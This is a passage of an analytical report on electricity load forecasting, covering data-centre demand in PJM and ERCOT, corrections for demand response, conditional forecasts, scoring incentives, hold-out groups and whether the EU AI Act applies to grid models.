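PJM now plans to buy the missing 6,831 MW separately, on fixed 15-year terms, according to Phillips's *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*. Federal regulators have accepted the plan but suspended it until 28 February 2027. If PJM signs those contracts and the data centres don't come, customers could be paying for the capacity into the 2040s.

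The forecast may already be falling. Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, cut its forecast of high-probability data centres by 11,000 MW in the summer, according to Phillips in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*. PJM's board had wanted to leave further large loads out of auctions from 2029/30, but federal regulators rejected its filing in October. Consumer advocates then asked the regulators to postpone the next auction, scheduled for 9 to 15 December. The monitor warned that data centres could add another $5 billion to $10 billion, according to Hall (2026) in *Electricity grid watchdog warns of higher prices after delayed PJM market reforms*.

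### Whether new supply attracts load

Data centres need grid connections, so a transmission line built for one that never arrives could attract another, making the growth forecast self-fulfilling. According to the Maryland consumer advocate, PJM's planners approved about $22 billion of new transmission from 2024 to 2026, mainly because of data-centre growth. It is too early to tell who will use those lines, but some users will be data centres that would have come anyway.

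High capacity prices probably do little to deter data centres. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for a 1,000 MW data centre costs about $110 million a year, less than 0.5% of the $30 billion it costs to build. Other customers pay the same price and have less reason to accept it. The monitor estimates that wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 and would have cost $103.40 without the data centres' effect on capacity charges.

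Suppose wholesale costs make up half of a household's bill and customers use 0.2% less electricity for every 1% their bills rise. The 11% rise in wholesale costs would then reduce consumption by about 1%. On a system the size of PJM, that is roughly 1,500 MW, far less than the 21,470 MW of data-centre load in the latest forecast.

Supply shortages could have a larger effect. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas to lack matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). Some developers are building their own power stations instead, so their demand may never appear on the grid's meters.

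New rules can also stop load from arriving. Senate Bill 6 requires large customers to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and to accept disconnection in an emergency. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres in Texas. If load in 2032 falls far below 367,790 MW, part of the gap will come from duplicate requests and part from rules that politicians adopted in response to the expected growth. Voters also object to data centres' water use and tax breaks, so the forecast is not the only cause of the political reaction.

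### The power stations of the 1970s

US utilities have previously built for demand that did not arrive. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year in the 1960s and early 1970s, and many utilities assumed this would continue. In the decade after the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to 2–3% a year. A utility that had planned for ten years of 7% growth would have expected demand to almost double. At 2.5% growth, demand would have risen by only 28%, so the forecast would have been more than 50% too high.

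In the Pacific Northwest, forecasts of a shortage led a group of public utilities, the Washington Public Power Supply System, to start building five nuclear reactors. It finished one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the unfinished ones. The federal agency that had backed the other three raised its wholesale rates several-fold from 1979 to 1984, and growth in the region's demand stalled. Building for the forecast growth appears to have made power so expensive that the growth stopped, though a recession also hit the region's aluminium and timber industries in those years, and high interest rates added to the cost of construction.

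The surplus may also have attracted some load, because in the 1980s utilities with too much capacity offered discounts to industrial customers. Overbuilding could therefore deter demand or encourage it, depending on whether customers had to pay for the idle plants.

Forecasters in the 1970s mostly extended the past growth of customers they already served, while today's forecasts depend on a few hundred projects whose developers can cancel or move. This makes large errors more likely, but regulators can limit the damage by asking each developer for a deposit. The earlier forecasts left many utilities with too many power stations, while PJM's have so far mostly raised the price of existing ones.

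### Evidence that could show cause

The monitor's estimates cover only the step from forecast to price. To find out whether a forecast creates load, an analyst could start by comparing the dates of customers' contracts and applications with the date regulators approved a line. If customers had signed contracts before the approval, the line served demand that was already coming, but if they applied only afterwards, the line may have attracted them.

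Batch Zero could provide a better test if ERCOT goes ahead with it. As with alert thresholds, an analyst could compare how many projects get built among those that only just qualify and those that narrowly miss. The comparison would be misleading if developers who narrowly missed were also less serious about building. A project that ERCOT turns away might also be built in Oklahoma instead, which would lower load in Texas without lowering total load.

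ERCOT has asked the developers of more than 400 data-centre projects for permission to publish their answers to its audit, but by 3 December the developers of only six projects had indicated that they were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT suspected that developers did not want to reveal their exact locations, so it will now ask only for the county. Duplicate projects will be hard for outside researchers to find without precise locations or the names of developers who refuse.

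## Correcting the forecasts and testing them fairly

ERCOT corrected its long-range forecast by discounting requests from data centres that might never connect to the grid. When customers respond to a forecast within hours or days, a forecaster has other options. The table applies them to the invented day with a no-response load of 80 GW, when customers cut their load by 0.5 GW for each gigawatt the forecast is above 76 GW.

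| Method | What it produces | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding back | 80 GW, the load without a response | An estimate of past responses |
| Response-aware forecast | 78.67 GW, the load with a response | An estimate of how the response changes with the forecast |
| Conditional forecast | 80 GW without an alert, 78 GW with one | Past outcomes with and without alerts |
| Hold-out group | Untouched outcomes for training the next model | Permission to leave some customers or equipment alone |

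### Adding estimated cuts back to the load

Suppose the meters record 78 GW and the operator estimates that customers cut their use by 2 GW. The operator adds the 2 GW back and trains its model on 80 GW. The model then forecasts how much power the grid would need if customers made no cuts, which the operator needs to know when deciding whether to ask for them.

PJM (2026) describes its version of this method in its load forecasting manual. PJM adds estimated cuts, and estimates for small-scale solar and batteries, to the hourly metered load. It then fits regression models to this "unrestricted" load and forecasts peaks up to 20 years ahead. PJM's *Addbacks in Load Forecast* (2024) gives Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, as an example of when metered and unrestricted load differed.

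PJM also corrects for events that customers don't choose. If a utility lowers the voltage by 5% to save power, PJM's manual gives a guideline of a 1.7% drop in the affected area's load, or 170 MW where customers were using 10,000 MW. After a large blackout, the local utility estimates how much power its customers would have used.

Unrestricted load is lower than no-response load even if every estimate is right, because some cuts are never estimated and added back. PJM requires an estimate when it dispatches customers who have a capacity commitment, and when those customers are paid for economic demand response. It requires none for customers enrolled only in economic demand response, or when a curtailment service provider or local utility starts a cut itself. The manual also has no estimate for a factory outside these programmes that switches off to lower its share of capacity costs, which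 depends on its demand during the five highest summer peaks.

The estimates depend on baselines. For customers who promise to cut their load by a set amount, PJM compares metered load with an estimate of what they would have used, such as their load on one of the previous ten days, their load just before and after the event, or a regression on the weather. The curtailment service provider picks the comparison day. If it has to show that it met its commitment, it has a reason to pick a day with high load, but it must supply data for all ten days so that PJM can check the choice.

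Other customers promise to bring their load down to a set level. PJM calculates their reduction by subtracting their metered load from their "peak load contribution", which is based on their use at earlier system peaks. Suppose a factory has a contribution of 10 MW, would have used 7 MW on the day and cuts to 4 MW. If we ignore line losses, the formula gives a reduction of 6 MW, but the factory has cut only 3 MW. PJM may use a different estimate to calculate unrestricted load, so this error doesn't necessarily affect the forecast.

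The formula can also preserve an outdated value, because subtracting the metered load from the contribution and then adding the metered load back gives the same contribution. If PJM dispatched the factory during all five summer peaks, the calculation of next year's contribution would start from 10 MW even if the factory's usual load had grown to 15 MW.

### How far an error in the record moves the forecast

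The effect of a missing or wrong correction depends on how many days and years it covers. Chernick, Knight and Chang (2019) tested this for New England in *The Effect of Uncleared Capacity Load Reductions on Peak Forecasts*, a study for the utility National Grid. ISO New England already added back load reductions from demand response, emergency measures, energy efficiency and small-scale solar, but not those from programmes outside its capacity auctions.

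The consultants did not have the operator's data, so they imitated its model using public data for every July and August day from 2002 to 2016. The imitation's forecast of the 2021 peak was within 0.2% of the operator's. The consultants then lowered past loads on the highest-load days, refitted the model and measured how far the 2021 forecast fell. The table shows the fall for each megawatt cut.

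| Days cut each year | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| All 62 | 0.49 | 1.40 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

A cut on five days has a small effect because the model fits all 62 days of each summer. But the forecast can fall by more than the cut, because lower loads in recent years tilt the trend downward and the model extends that trend. In a simplified example with one load per year, Chernick and colleagues cut the load by 1,000 MW in each of the last five of 15 years, and the 2021 forecast fell by 1,400 MW.

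A model trained on uncorrected load can therefore be wrong whether or not the programme continues. Suppose a programme cuts load by 1,000 MW on the five highest days of each summer for five years, and the forecast falls by 240 MW. The forecast is then 760 MW too high if the programme continues and 240 MW too low if it stops. If the programme makes the same cut on 50 days a year for ten years, the forecast falls by 1,810 MW, so it is 810 MW too low even if the programme continues.

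Chernick and colleagues found that the size of the cut had almost no effect on these ratios, so they can also be applied to baseline errors. Suppose customers cut 1,000 MW but the baseline captures only 39% of it, as one did for automatically enrolled households in Sacramento. The operator adds back 390 MW and leaves 610 MW in the record. After five years with five such days a year, the forecast is about 146 MW too low as an estimate of load without customer response. After ten years with 20 such days a year, it is about 700 MW too low. A baseline that overstates the cut raises the forecast in the same way.

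These ratios apply to the model that ISO New England used in 2017. ISO New England now uses a shorter history and a separate model for each hour, so the ratios would differ. Any operator could repeat the test by changing the past loads in its data and refitting its own model.

### Predicting the response

An operator deciding how many generators to run needs to know the load after customers have responded. A response-aware forecast starts with the no-response load and subtracts the expected response to get a number that will come true once published. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the reaction well enough to simulate it can use the simulation to retrain as often as necessary. In the 80 GW example, the developer could test forecasts of 80, 78, 79 GW and so on in the simulation and publish only the final 78.67 GW.

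A rough estimate of customers' reaction is often good enough. If the forecaster assumes that customers cut 0.2 GW per gigawatt of forecast above 76 GW, instead of the true 0.5, she publishes 79.33 GW and the load is 78.33 GW. Her forecast is 1 GW too high, compared with 2 GW if she had ignored the reaction. If she assumes 0.8, she publishes 78.22 GW and her forecast is 0.67 GW too low. In this example, any assumed value between 0 and 2 gives a smaller error than no correction.

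Her forecast would be less accurate if she started from uncorrected metered load. The 78 GW reading already includes the cut, so if she trained a model on it and then corrected for the reaction, she would count the cut twice. She would publish 77.33 GW, and the load would be 79.33 GW. A response-aware forecast of this kind therefore has to start by adding the cut back to the metered load.

PJM combines the two for "peak shaving" programmes, which commit to cutting load on hot days. It adds their past cuts back to the load record, calculates how much each programme would have lowered the peaks in every past year, and reduces the forecast accordingly. It compares each programme's actual cuts with its commitment over three years and can revise the reduction. Each programme must cut load whenever an index of temperature and humidity reaches its trigger. Because the trigger depends on weather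 and not on PJM's load forecast, lowering the forecast does not cancel the cuts it assumes.

Most responses come without such a commitment. Esteban-Perez, Bunn and Ghiassi-Farrokhfal (2024), in *Estimating the Unobservable Components of Electricity Demand Response with Inverse Optimization*, try to infer them from net demand, the flow metered where a home connects to the grid. Net demand combines electricity use that doesn't respond to prices, use that does, and any solar power the household generates. The researchers assume that each household weighs its bill against the inconvenience of changing its habits, then search for the preferences and limits that best explain the meter readings.

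Suppose, for example, that a household values the inconvenience of giving up x kWh at a × x² cents. If it is paid p cents per kWh, it will give up p/(2a) kWh. If it gives up 0.4 kWh at 40 cents per kWh, a must be 50, and the model predicts that it will give up 0.6 kWh at 60 cents per kWh. If the household can give up at most 0.5 kWh, the model also needs to learn that limit.

Esteban-Perez and colleagues tested their method on two datasets. For a US household with separately metered appliances, the method's estimates of flexible and inflexible use matched the appliance data well. For data from a Japanese study in which prices varied by time of day, the method predicted net demand better than standard statistical and machine-learning models. But the US data had no time-varying prices and the Japanese data had no appliance readings, so neither test compared an inferred price response with a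 measured one.

The method estimates the baseline and the response together, which avoids carrying an error from one step to the next. A load forecaster would still need to know how her forecast changes prices, and she would need prices that sometimes vary independently of the weather.

Even a correct response-aware forecast can mislead someone who has to choose how strongly to act. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk, a prediction of 30% may come true because it leads to milder treatment, leaving the patient with a risk that stronger treatment could have reduced. Similarly, an operator who sees only a forecast of 78.67 GW cannot tell how much load would return if customers stopped responding.

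### A separate forecast for each action

A conditional forecast gives the operator the expected load with and without an alert. For the hot day, that might be 80 GW if the operator issues no alert and 78 GW if it does. The 2 GW difference is the expected effect of the alert.

Conditional forecasts can solve the problem of forecasts that cannot come true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 infections exceeds 50%. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents the infections and they always occur without it, so no single forecast is correct. A forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the officials decide.

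For the contracts that cut exactly 3 GW when the forecast reaches 78 GW, a forecast of 80 GW without the contracts and 77 GW with them is also correct. With retraining, the forecasts settle instead of alternating between 80 GW and 77 GW, because each outcome updates only the forecast for the action the operator took.

Boeken and colleagues prove that conditioning on an action guarantees a correct forecast if the forecast affects the outcome only through that action and no hidden cause influences both the action and the outcome. The outcome for each action then doesn't depend on the numbers the forecaster publishes. If she knows only which quantities affect which, and not how strongly, these conditions are also necessary. If either fails, a correct forecast may still exist, as in the gradual 80 GW example, but she can't rely on that.

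Public grid forecasts can easily break the condition. If factories read "80 GW without an alert" and switch off before the operator decides whether to issue one, the load without an alert will be below 80 GW. The operator could keep both forecasts private until it decides, or also condition them on what the factories do.

A model's estimate of an alert's effect can also be wrong if its inputs omit something that influences both the alert and the load. Suppose operators tend to issue alerts when a large power station is in trouble, and news of the trouble leads households to save electricity. Load on alert days will be lower partly because of the news, so a model trained on those days will overstate the effect of the alert. Recording the trouble and adding it to the model's inputs would reduce this error.

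### Only one number can be checked

The operator either issues an alert or does not, so the day's load tests only one of the two forecasts. A forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy could exploit this.

Suppose the load without an alert averages 80 GW with a standard deviation of 2 GW. With an alert it averages 78 GW with a standard deviation of 1 GW, because contracts limit the highest loads. The operator issues an alert if the no-alert forecast exceeds 81 GW. If a forecaster honestly reports 80 and 78 GW, the operator issues no alert and her average squared error is 4. If she instead falsely reports 82 GW for the load without an alert, the operator issues one. Only her 78 GW forecast can then be checked against the actual load, so her average squared error falls to 1.

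Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary accuracy scores cannot prevent this misreporting in general, even when a correct conditional forecast exists. One of their remedies is for the operator to pay the forecaster according to the result the operator cares about, such as the total cost of electricity and power cuts. If the operator always takes the action that looks best in the forecast, the forecaster then has no reason to push it towards a worse one. The operator can also add a bonus for accuracy on the action taken, as long as the bonus is too small for the forecaster to gain by steering it to a worse action.

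Another remedy is to subtract the variation that even a perfect forecaster could not predict. In the example, the honest forecaster then scores 4 − 4 = 0 and the dishonest one 1 − 1 = 0, so lying no longer improves the score. This does not penalise the false 82 GW forecast, though, because there is still no outcome to compare it with.

The operator has to estimate that variation from repeated cases, though real hot days are rarely similar enough to count as repeats. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that load will exceed 80 GW on each of 20 similar alert days, and load exceeds it on eight of them, or 40%. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is 0.01, and the correction is 0.4 × 0.6 / 19, or about 0.013. Subtracting the correction leaves an error slightly below zero, so these days give no evidence that 30% was wrong.

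To test both numbers, the operator has to take each action some of the time. It could withhold the alert at random on a tenth of the days when it would normally issue one. A method that Boeken and colleagues take from earlier work divides each score by the probability of the action taken, so a day without an alert would count nine times as much as a day with one. But if there are 20 alert days a year, only about two of them would go without an alert. The operator would also lose the 2 GW cut on those days, so it should try this only when it has plenty of generation.

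### Choosing the size of a hold-out group

Withholding action from a random group of customers or equipment gives far more data than withholding it on a few days. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose the following procedure for medical risk scores:

1. Near the end of the period in which a model is in use, choose a group at random.
2. Calculate no scores for this group, and treat its members as doctors would if the model did not exist.
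3. Train the next model only on what happens to them.
4. Use that model for everyone else in the next period, then choose a new group.

Members of the held-out group still receive ordinary care. On a grid, held-out transformers would still get routine inspections and repairs, so the new model would predict failures under ordinary maintenance rather than with no maintenance at all.

A larger group produces a better model but leaves more cases without its benefits. With N cases in total and n in the hold-out group, the total cost is

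total cost = u × n + m(n) × (N − n),

where u is the average cost of a case without the model and m(n) is the average cost of a case with a model trained on n held-out cases. The best size is the point where the harm of holding out one more case equals the benefit of a slightly better model for everyone else.

Suppose a utility has 100,000 transformers. Failures and repairs cost an average of $100 per transformer under ordinary maintenance, and $60 + $1,600/n when a model guides the work.

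| Held-out units | Cost of held-out units | Cost of other units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $50,000 | $6.29 million | $6.34 million |
| 2,000 | $200,000 | $5.96 million | $6.16 million |
| 8,000 | $800,000 | $5.54 million | $6.34 million |

The best holdout size is 2,000 transformers. Holding out 1,500 too few is as bad as holding out 6,000 too many, which illustrates why Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side. In this example, the best size grows with the square root of the total number of transformers, so a utility with 400,000 would need to hold out only 4,000.

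Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin can help prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated a best group size of 10,271, or 2.6%. A more flexible method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of pre-eclampsia cases. They used published statistics and synthetic data, and did not run a trial.

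The function m(n) is the hardest part to estimate. A developer can train models on smaller samples of existing data to see how accuracy improves with sample size, but still has to work out what better accuracy is worth. For a utility, this means estimating how many outages and fires a better ranking of transformers would prevent.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that cases that were scored but not treated are not a substitute for a random group. These cases are likely to be at lower risk than average, like the transformers that inspectors chose to leave in service.

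A hold-out group can also stop being independent of the model. Inspectors who have learned from the model that old, corroded units are risky may start replacing similar units in the hold-out group. The utility could assign different crews to the hold-out group and the rest of the units, but this fails if crews remember what they learned from the model in an earlier period.

### When withholding action is unacceptable

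Using a hold-out group means deliberately exposing some people to a risk that a model might have reduced. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no hold-out group can be worse, because retraining on altered outcomes makes the model inaccurate for everyone. In their theory, the costs of keeping an old model, or of retraining it on altered outcomes, grow at least in proportion to the population. With well-chosen hold-out groups and more frequent updates as the population grows, costs rise more slowly, increasing about fourfold when the population grows eightfold.

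These results assume that risks change over time, that more accurate scores reduce harm, and that nobody can reliably infer the untreated risk from records of treatment. The last assumption may not hold for some grid forecasts. Operators record which customers they dispatched, so if nearly all of the load reduction comes from those customers, adding it back to the measured load may be accurate enough without a hold-out group.

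Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a hold-out group cannot be used when leaving even one case without a score is unacceptable. A utility cannot reasonably keep a line live in a dangerous wind to see whether it starts a fire, so it has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the damage patrols find after a shutoff. Hold-out groups are easier to justify for private peak alerts to households, or for equipment whose failure would affect few customers and create no danger.

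### What operators should record

A later test can only be as good as the record made at the time. An operator would need:

- every version of the forecast, unrounded, with its publication time and whether it assumed a response
- who received the forecast, and any alerts or prices based on it
- what those people did, when they did it, and any other reason they had, such as a breakdown or a high price
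- the estimated response, with a range and the baseline method used
- the metered load, with the date of the data
- the probability of each action, if chance played a part

The date of the data matters because meter records change. Utilities in PJM's region can revise their loads for the current month and the previous three, so two analysts could score the same forecast against different numbers.

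With this record, the operator can compare each type of forecast with the right outcome.

| Type of forecast | Day without action | Day with action |
|---|---|---|
| No-response load | Metered load | Metered load plus estimated response, as a range |
| Response-aware | Metered load | Metered load |
| Conditional | Metered load tests the "no alert" number | Metered load tests the "alert" number |

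"Without action" means that the operator took no action. Some customers may still have cut their load after seeing the forecast, so the metered load may be below the no-response load even on these days.

The operator should report separate scores for days with and without action, because a yearly average can hide large errors on a few hot days. But the difference between the scores does not measure the response, because operators act on the hottest days, when loads are also hardest to predict.

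Suppose a model of no-response load is accurate on mild days but 0.5 GW too low on hot ones, and customers cut 2 GW on the hot days. Metered load is then 1.5 GW below the forecast. An analyst who assumed the model was equally accurate on all days would conclude that customers had cut 1.5 GW. Adding that estimate back to metered load would reproduce the forecast and hide the model's error, as could have happened in California.

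She can reduce this bias by comparing days with similar weather and forecasts on which the operator made different decisions. The comparison is still misleading if the operator had unrecorded reasons for acting on some of those days. Making decisions at random or adding random noise to the forecast avoids that problem, but both have drawbacks for the grid.

### Feedback loops under the EU AI Act

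Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that occur. A load model that keeps retraining on demand lowered by its own forecasts could have this problem. The article does not prescribe adding back, hold-out groups or any other specific correction.

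The article may or may not apply to a grid forecast, depending on how the operator uses the forecast. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, includes machine-based systems that infer how to generate predictions, so a neural network that forecasts load would probably qualify. To count as high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of uses, the network would also have to be a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply.

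The Act's recitals describe such safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover a day-ahead load forecast used to schedule power stations or trade electricity. It is more likely to cover a model that disconnects equipment to prevent a dangerous overload. The list does not mention forecasting, so it is less clear whether the rule covers systems in between, such as a failure model that helps to decide on shutoffs.

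A provider that believes a system on the list is not high-risk must document its reasons before releasing it, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. A recital reproduced by AI Act Explorer says monitoring after release helps providers deal with the risks of systems that keep learning. It also says providers should report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

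The duties for high-risk systems on the list were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027.
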